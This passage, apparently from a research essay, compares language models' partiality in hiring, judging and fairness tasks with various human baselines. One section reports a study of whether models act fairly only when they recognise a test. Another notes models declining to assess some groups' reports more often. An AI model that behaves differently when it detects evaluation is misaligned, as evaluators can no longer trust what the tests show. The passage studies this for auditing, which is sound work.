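People tended to think that some nurses perform surgery, which makes Person X's claim more reasonable. Suppose someone gives the man a 70% chance of being the doctor and the woman 30%, and thinks doctors are ten times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. If the man has performed surgery, the probability that he is a doctor is 96% (700 / (700 + 30)). If the woman has, the probability that she is a doctor is 81% (300 / (300 + 70)). Someone who holds these beliefs and calls Person X inaccurate contradicts themselves more clearly than the models did.

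This doesn't explain why Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justice every time, since a factual mistake isn't necessarily unjust. The models also drew fewer distinctions than people did. People objected less when Person X made the same kind of claim about butchers or firefighters, and didn't object significantly when it was about construction workers. Both models condemned all three claims.

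Harsh ratings didn't always lead to harsh treatment. When Vitali and Banaji let the models give Person X up to 30 imaginary cents, Claude gave nothing, but it gave 15 cents to someone who said the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave Person X 14 cents and the other person 15. People, who were dividing real money, also gave Person X less.

The belief that a man is more likely than a woman to be a pilot is not partial in itself, because it gives nobody's interests less weight. It can lead to partiality if an employer relies on that belief instead of the applicant's record.

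### Partial treatment in a harmless-looking log

Partial treatment can be hard to see even in a complete record of a model's actions. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, divided 20 agents into two groups with invented names, Kappa and Tilon. Over 500 turns, agents met random partners and chose to compliment, criticize, cooperate with or gossip to them, offer them an alliance, or do nothing in particular. Each action changed the agents' trust in one another, scored from 0 to 1.

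All six models directed more of their friendly actions toward their own group when agents could see the group names. By the end, trust within groups was 0.014 to 0.100 higher than trust between them, depending on the model. With the names hidden, trust was about equal within and between groups.

Llama 3.1 8B complimented its own group 11.9 percentage points more often than the other, yet no action's overall share changed by more than 0.6 points when the names became visible. Counting the actions would not have revealed this favoritism, so an auditor has to check who received each one. For example, an agent that compliments 91% of its own group and 79% of an equally large other group compliments 85% of everyone, as does an agent that compliments 85% of each group.

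The six models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Lee did not test people, so the experiment is better evidence about auditing than about whether models or people are more partial.

### How employers treat matched applicants

Economists audit employers by sending them fictitious applications that differ in the applicant's name. The employers don't know they are being tested, so the results show how they act, whatever they would say about equality.

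Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Employers contacted 24% of applicants within 30 days. Applicants with Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back, a gap equal to 9% of the Black contact rate.

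The average hides large differences between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but only because some companies favored men and others favored women. Screening software probably doesn't explain why companies differed, since the gaps were similar regardless of which outside firm ran a company's hiring website.

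### How models treat matched applicants

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this method to 14 models. Each model saw a real job posting with one fictitious applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screen. The race test used 24,024 pairs of applicants per model. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, where a positive gap means the model favored white or male applicants.

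| Judge | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| Large US employers | 2.1 | about 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | about 0 | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | 0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's racial gap almost exactly matched the employers'. No later model significantly favored white or male applicants, and most of them significantly favored Black applicants, women or both. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favor of Black applicants, at 3.01 points, so it was more partial than the average employer, but in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4 mini's gaps were too small to distinguish from zero.

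*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) tested newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage and found almost no unequal treatment. The models were Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap in callbacks by race was 0.2 points, and the 95% interval excludes gaps larger than 0.5 points in either direction. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

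Vohra and Ravikiran also examined whether models are fair only when they can tell they are being tested. In a version that made the test obvious, models ranked four copies of one application under names associated with different races. They always declared a tie, and when later asked the purpose of the request, they volunteered that it was a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also declared ties between applications that differed only in a hobby, so a tie between otherwise identical applications is little evidence of how they treat race.

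In a disguised version, the four applications also differed in quality, and the models identified a fairness test in only 2% of their unprompted answers. Black applicants still did no worse. After extra testing, the interval for hiring ruled out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four. At least in hiring, then, these models' fairness in the obvious test carried over into decisions where the test was hard to spot. The results for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one earlier research had found. Being first on the list helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic trait.

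### When the profile states the group

Names are a weak signal of someone's group, and models may respond differently when an application states the group outright. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, gave 29 models profiles that stated the group, for 177 occupations. The table shows how much more or less often each group received a positive decision. It compares the 20 instruction-tuned models with pooled results from experiments on human employers.

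| Applicants compared | Human employers | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black with white | 32% less | 9% more |
| Women with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Disabled with non-disabled | 41% less | 6% less |

The models were less partial than employers on race and disability and more partial on sex. The employers' figure for race is much larger than the 9% in Kline and colleagues' audit, so how much less partial the models are on race depends on which employers they are compared with.

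Much of the effect comes from tuning, which made the advantages for women and Black applicants about five times as large as in the base versions of the same models and more than doubled the penalty for disabled applicants. In the one model family with fully open training data, safety examples that called for treating a group equally covered disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. Wang and colleagues think this imbalance helps explain why disabled applicants didn't benefit. If so, training a model to give fair answers also changes its decisions, but unevenly, and sometimes so much that the model favors a group.

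### Pay, refusals and real applicants

A model that is fair about callbacks can still be unfair about pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended paying them less. Some models recommended paying women about 89 cents for every dollar they recommended for men.

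*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) found a smaller gap in the same direction. Five models, most of them old or small, estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%, whether it was acting as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The versions also differed in wording. For example, one man's résumé had "technical lead" where the matching woman's had "people manager". When Keita and colleagues kept the wording the same, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as experts.

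Audits can also miss partiality when a model declines to judge some people more often than others. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models decide whether to believe reports from people with different descriptions. Models more often declined to assess reports from people described as Black, but trusted those reports slightly more when they did assess them. An audit that drops refusals would record only the extra trust. Gao and colleagues excluded replies that contained neither "yes" nor "no", so their method could not detect such a gap.

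Real applicants differ in much more than their names. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million applications that one company's machine-learning software screened for 150 employers. A common American test flags a job when one group's recommendation rate is below 80% of the most favored group's. By this test, 26% of Black applicants had applied for at least one job where the software put their group at a disadvantage. Pooling all the jobs hid the problem, because good results in some offset bad ones in others.

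The applicants were not matched, so differences in their qualifications may explain some of the disparity, and the software may not have used language models. But the study points to a danger in any shared system. People who applied for several jobs screened by the same vendor were more likely to be rejected from all of them than they would have been if the decisions were independent. The researchers found no such pattern in Kline and colleagues' data. An applicant rejected by one biased employer can try another, but that helps less if both use the same model.

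### Why the hiring audits are hard to compare

Kline and colleagues recorded whether companies contacted people they believed to be real. The models in both callback audits answered a short prompt, mostly without reasoning first. If an employer screened applicants with the same prompt, the model's "yes" would be actual treatment, but real prompts usually include more about the company and what it wants. Keita and colleagues cite research by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favor of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps.

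Employers also contacted a smaller share of applicants (24%) than Vohra and Ravikiran's models approved (56%), and a gap in percentage points means something different at each rate. If the odds ratio stayed the same, the employers' gap of 2.1 points would be about 2.8 points at a rate of 56%. That is still far above the newest models' upper limit of 0.5, so the higher callback rate doesn't explain their near-zero result. The result could still depend on the short prompts or on the small set of 12 profiles per field.

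### Whether models or people have the wider gap

A study can measure the gap between stated and actual fairness only if it records both the views and the decisions of the same respondents. Kline and colleagues didn't ask recruiters what they thought about equality, and the callback audits of models didn't ask the models. Recruiters and models would presumably both endorse equal treatment. If so, the gap on race is narrower for the newest models in short hiring prompts than for large American employers. Some slightly older models also fell short of equal treatment, mostly by favoring Black applicants or women.

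Vitali and Banaji did collect statements and judgments from the same respondents, and their results point the other way. The models condemned Person X more harshly than people did, while relying more on sex in their own first guesses. But those two models are old, and their belief that nurses never perform surgery made much of the condemnation consistent. The evidence doesn't yet show whether the gap between fair answers and fair treatment is wider in models or in people overall, and the answer may differ between race, sex and disability.

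## Which people are the fair comparison

How partial a model looks depends on which people it is compared with and how they were questioned. On race, for example, the tuned models in Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment look much less partial than the employers in the pooled experiments. They look about as partial as the large companies in Kline and colleagues' audit, but in the opposite direction.

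### Ordinary people

Most of the human figures for moral dilemmas come from lay people. These figures are a sensible baseline for finding out whether a model's judgments would surprise the public that uses it, but a poor one for finding out whether it judges well, since the public may share a prejudice. The average lay person may also resemble few actual people. In Romano and colleagues' national samples, for example, people slightly favored compatriots on average, but many did the opposite.

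The choice of lay people also matters. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues argued that psychologists had drawn conclusions about humanity mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies, whose members are psychologically unusual by world standards. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, applied this argument to language models. They put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and among the farthest from those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

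GPT's answers resembled people's less in countries culturally further from the United States (r = −0.70 across 49 nations), with cultural distance accounting for about half of the variation. A model that matches "humans" in an American sample may therefore match Pakistanis poorly. The GPT model tested is long out of date, but Haslett and colleagues found a similar American lean in newer models, including Chinese ones.

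A narrow sample can also distort measurements of partiality. Atari and colleagues describe people in WEIRD societies as more trusting of strangers and less loyal to their local groups than people elsewhere. If so, a Western sample makes humans look less partial than they are. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, people favored their relatives more than the models did. These people were mostly young Europeans, so a worldwide sample might have widened the gap.

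But Westerners aren't necessarily less partial in every respect. Americans in Romano and colleagues' samples favored compatriots about as much as the worldwide average, and favoritism toward newly formed groups was stronger in more individualist countries.

A representative national sample avoids some of these problems and suits a model that serves one country, such as a system that ranks applicants for public housing. But *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) points out that the World Values Survey, which uses such samples, represents only a country's mainstream views. If the model is partial against a small minority, a comparison with the national average may not reveal it, because the majority may be partial against that minority too.

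A world sample seems the obvious choice for a chatbot with users everywhere, though someone has to decide how to weight it. Weighting countries equally gives Uruguay's 3.4 million people as much influence as India's 1.4 billion, while weighting by population means that India and China make up about a third of the average. The Moral Machine's volunteers chose to take part, so they don't represent the world under either weighting.

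### Federal judges and law students

Trained professionals are the natural baseline when a model might do their work. Posner and Saran (2026) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges and 91 law students in *Judge AI*, an experiment that first circulated in January 2025. They took the human data from earlier research by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn.

The case was an appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his support toward the crimes. Some participants received a precedent that didn't require this proof, which supported the conviction, and others received one that did, which supported reversing it. The general was either a Croat who expressed deep regret and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. GPT-4o decided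 each of the four versions 25 times.

The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, in percent. The figures follow from the differences and effect sizes that Posner and Saran report.

| Who decided | Precedent for conviction, sympathetic general | Precedent for conviction, unsympathetic general | Precedent for reversal, sympathetic general | Precedent for reversal, unsympathetic general |
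|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 40 | 100 | 83 | 88 |
| Law students | 91 | 92 | 60 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 96 | 80 | 72 |

Across both precedents, the judges upheld 93% of the unsympathetic general's convictions and 56% of the sympathetic general's. The students upheld about 77% for each. GPT-4o upheld 84% for the unsympathetic general and 90% for the sympathetic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o was therefore much less partial between the two men than the judges were, and about as partial as the students.

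In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) also asked law professors to predict the judges' behavior. The professors expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character, but the precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal considerations but never mentioned the defendant's character. Anyone who took the human baseline from published opinions would therefore have concluded that the judges were impartial.

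The choice of baseline also affects whether GPT-4o's behavior counts as a success. If the judges' sympathy is a bias, GPT-4o improves on them, but if experienced judges know when strict rules produce injustice, a model that decides like a law student lacks that knowledge. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The experiment measures how the groups differ but can't show which of them is right.

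Some of the judges' leniency may not have been partiality. Posner and Saran note that a judge could take a general's later remorse as a hint about what he had intended at the time. The two generals also differed in nationality, so prejudice against Serbs could explain part of the gap. With 31 judges spread over four versions, each figure for them is based on only about eight people.

GPT-4o and the judges didn't have quite the same materials, either. The trial judgment was about 164,000 words, too long for GPT-4o, so the model worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The judges could open both in full. Prompting did not make GPT-4o decide like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude wrote and the two researchers lightly edited, reports that the model dismissed sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant even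 when told to consider them.

### A second case, with a different result

The sequel used a more ordinary dispute and fixed the problem with the documents. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had tested on 61 federal judges. A passenger badly injured in a car accident had sued the driver, who was her friend. The judge had to decide whether to apply Nebraska law, which would award her the full $750,000 for pain and other non-economic losses, or Kansas law, which would award only $250,000. Some versions made the passenger more sympathetic and others the driver, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

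GPT-5 received all the original materials word for word and chose the legally expected answer in all 200 runs. The judges did so in 52% of cases. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favored the more sympathetic party.

In the car accident case, GPT-5 and the judges were therefore about equally partial between the parties, whereas GPT-4o had been far less partial than the judges in the war crimes case. The human baseline can change with the task, even within one profession. A developer who tested a model only on the war crimes case would overestimate how much less partial it is than judges in car accident cases.

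The judges' lower score, 52% against 100%, is mostly not evidence of partiality. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the expected answer called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges wanted a badly injured woman to be fully compensated. A judge who favored full compensation for every injured plaintiff, sympathetic or not, would reach the same verdict if the two parties swapped identities, and would be disagreeing with the law more than favoring particular people. One of the two legal doctrines in the experiment also gave judges some discretion, so some of the decisions counted as errors may have been legitimate.

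### Panels

When a group makes the decision, as in an appeals court or a transplant committee, the right human baseline is a panel. A panel's vote usually doesn't average out its members' favoritism.

Suppose that each judge favors their own country by 10 points. When a citizen of A and a citizen of B have equally good cases, judges from A side with A's citizen 60% of the time, and judges from B do so 40% of the time. If two judges from A and one from B vote independently, the majority sides with A's citizen in

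0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 55.2%

of cases. The average of the three individual judges is only 53.3%. A panel of three judges from A does so in 64.8% of cases, more than any of its members alone. A majority vote strengthens a lean that most of the members share, so comparing a model with the average individual can make the existing human system look fairer than it is.

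The result depends on the members voting independently. Discussion might make them more careful, or it might let the majority persuade the third judge. A panel that has equal numbers from each country and breaks ties by coin toss has no average lean. This makes it a demanding baseline, suitable for testing whether a model beats the best practical human arrangement, but a misleading one if nobody would pay for such a panel.

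### People after reflection

Developers may care more about the judgments people would endorse after learning the facts, hearing objections and thinking again than about their first reactions. Of the baselines made up of real people, this one comes closest to the ideal observer. It is useful for deciding how a model should judge, because few people would want a model to copy their snap judgments.

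Reflection has no obvious end point, and its effect depends on what people reflect on. For example, participants in Waytz and colleagues' study favored relatives more after writing about loyalty than after writing about justice. A researcher could therefore make the human baseline more or less partial by choosing what participants reflect on.

Thinking time is easier to control. Sauter and Schirmer asked people for their gut feeling, while some of their models reasoned at length before answering. The judges in the car accident case had 50 minutes. A fair comparison matches quick human answers with models that reply immediately, and considered answers with models that reason first.

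### Whoever decides now

For a hospital, court or employer considering a model, the most relevant baseline is whoever makes the decision now. This comparison shows whether switching to the model would reduce partiality there. It is weak evidence that the model is good enough, since being less partial than a prejudiced recruiter is a low standard. The baseline should also include the safeguards around the decision. If an appeals court corrects some of a judge's partiality, the fair comparison is with the outcome after appeal.

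This baseline is also becoming harder to separate from the models. In Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), 22.4% of judges reported using AI tools weekly or daily, mostly for legal research and reviewing documents. A study that recruits judges today and lets them work as usual may be comparing a model with people who use one. Banning the tools would isolate human judgment, but the results would not show how courts now decide cases.

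### What a matched test needs

Whichever people a study chooses, it should give them and the models the same test. Han, Hosseini and colleagues did this for fairness in *Fair Like Us?* (September 2026). They used the answers of 150 people who had imagined themselves as one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. Each model answered as 150 simulated participants. The study paired each simulated participant with a person and gave it the same ten problems in the same order, along with its own earlier answers.

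In one problem, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the participant, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 together. This division is proportional because $73 is more than $59, a quarter of the total. It isn't envy-free if another pirate holds items that the participant values at more than $73. Some problems also used weaker standards, for example a share that would reach a quarter of the total if it included one more item.

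Han and colleagues asked some participants whether their share was acceptable and others whether they would keep it or swap with another pirate. The researchers counted keeping the share as judging it fair. The table shows how often people and five of the models judged their share fair, in percent.

| Respondent | Called the share acceptable | Kept the share when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 31 |
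| Phi-4 14B | 63 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30 | 26 |

DeepSeek-R1 applied a much stricter standard than people when asked about acceptability, but a looser one when offered a swap. Using only one of these questions would lead to the wrong general conclusion about the model, and asking people one question and the model the other would show almost nothing about how they compare.

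Most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did and accepted other divisions less often. The models that reasoned most almost never accepted a share that met only a weaker standard, while people did so about half the time. When items can't be split, an envy-free division may not exist, so a model negotiating for someone could turn down a deal that the person would have taken.

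The study also tested partiality toward oneself by showing some participants what each bundle was worth to its owner. When a swap would have benefited both pirates, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80% of the time. A substantial share of people accepted swaps that helped another pirate but left them worse off, while most models never did. Phi-4 and two Gemini models were more likely than people to make swaps that helped only themselves.

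These results don't show that the models would favor one stranger over another. The prompt assigned each model the role of a pirate with its own share, and playing that role well means protecting the pirate's interests. Han and colleagues leave judgments by impartial observers to future research. Their human participants came mainly from the United States and Canada, so the matched design still relies on a narrow sample.

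A matched test must therefore give people and models the same role, whether they judge a dispute between strangers or answer as a relative of the victim. The answer options must also match, since GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities disappeared when Khan and colleagues let it choose "No preference". People and models also need the same documents, whereas GPT-4o and the federal judges worked from different ones.

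Equal stakes are the hardest condition to meet, because money and reputation mean nothing to a model. The simplest solution is to make the choices hypothetical for everyone and test on a smaller group of people whether real payments change the result. Romano and colleagues ran this test in three countries and found that real payments did not change the result.

Repeated answers from one model aren't equivalent to answers from many people, even when the test is perfectly matched. Posner and Saran point out that judges differ because of their experiences and ways of thinking, whereas GPT-4o's runs differ only by chance. A hundred runs therefore show how consistently one model behaves, but not how a hundred different AI judges would behave.

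### How much people agree with one another

*Fair Like Us?* found that the models' answers matched those of the people they were paired with between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model, scored 61%. Whether these rates are low depends on how often people agree with one another.

Suppose that three quarters of people accept a certain share and a quarter reject it. A model that always accepts it agrees with 75% of them, and no fixed answer could do better. Two people chosen at random agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 for both accepting, plus 0.25 × 0.25 for both rejecting). The model's answer therefore predicts a person's answer better than another person's answer does, just because the model always gives the majority answer.

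In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, longevity, working conditions and other respects. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The respondents were choosing a life for themselves, not deciding whom to save, so the result is not evidence about partiality. But it shows why a study should report how often people agree with one another. Without that figure, readers may think a model that agrees with people 65% of the time is a poor match, even if people agree with one another only 60% of the time.

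A model can also agree with most individuals and still be unrepresentative. In the example, a quarter of people reject the share and the model never does. If that quarter is mostly one religious or ethnic group, the model agrees with most people overall but always disagrees with the same people. A study should therefore report how the answers divide, preferably within each group, as well as the average agreement.

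### Two benches

Who is in the human baseline matters most when people favor their own groups. In the two-country example, the judges' opposing favoritism partly canceled out, while the model's skew did not. In a second example, each judge favors their own country by 10 points, and a model always favors A by 4.

If half the judges on a bench favor A and the other half favor B equally strongly, their average lean is zero. A model that leans slightly toward one side is more partial than that average, even if it is less partial than every judge on the bench.

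If 90% of the judges come from A, the average lean is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points toward A,

and the model is better. More generally, if a share p of the judges comes from A, the bench leans toward A by 20p − 10 points. The bench and the model are equally partial when 70% of the judges come from A, or when only 30% do and the bench leans 4 points toward B. Between these values the bench is less partial on average, and outside them the model is.

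Many real benches resemble the second one. A country's judges are mostly its own citizens, even in cases that involve foreigners. In such courts, a skewed model could still reduce partiality, as long as its skew is smaller than the judges' shared favoritism.

Individual outcomes also matter on the evenly split bench, not just the average. A citizen of B has a 40% chance of winning before a judge from A and a 60% chance before a judge from B, so two people with identical cases can be treated very differently. Someone who loses before a judge from A isn't helped by another citizen of B having been luckier. The evenly split bench is better if the aim is to treat the two nationalities equally overall, but the model is better if the aim is to give each person as impartial a judge as possible, because it leans by 4 points in every case and each judge on the bench leans by 10.

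This assumes the operator lets the model's answers vary. A system that always gives the model's more probable answer would decide every balanced case for A's citizen, and a lean of 4 points would become one of 50.

### One model in place of many judges

Replacing many judges with one model also changes who suffers from mistakes. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model, and it wrongly rejects the same people every time, the chance is 10%, even though the average error rate hasn't changed.

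Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Han and colleagues warn that many systems with the same strict rule might refuse the same divisions everywhere. The clustered rejections that Stanford HAI described in hiring software suggest that the danger is real.

Human errors aren't independent either, so the example exaggerates the loss. People in nearly every country in the Moral Machine data favored women, and the federal judges shared a reluctance to cap damages. When people all lean the same way, a second human opinion gives little protection. Using several models may not help much either, because models from different developers often share a skew, such as a lean toward the West.

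A single model's errors are, however, easier to find and correct than a human judge's. An 80% chance of detecting a 4-point lean requires about 1,200 balanced test cases. No judge could hear that many, but a model can work through them in an afternoon. Correcting the model then corrects all its later decisions, while changing a whole profession's habits takes much longer.

The same property makes updates risky. In the car accident case, Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o sometimes avoided the cap on damages, as human judges did, whereas GPT-5 always applied the expected law. A court system that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would immediately treat injured people differently, even though no legislature or appeals court had decided that it should.

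Other people can also learn from disagreements between judges. A dissent or a conflict between two courts shows that a question is difficult and gives the losing side an argument to use on appeal. Fourteen American state supreme courts have struck down caps on damages of the kind that the federal judges were reluctant to apply. If every court had used a model that applied such caps without hesitation, higher courts might have had fewer rulings against the caps to consider.

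Random variation in a model's answers can't replace this, because it doesn't come from a different view of the case. In close cases, Posner still prefers a person: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." That is an argument for accountability, and it would hold even if the person were slightly less fair than the model.
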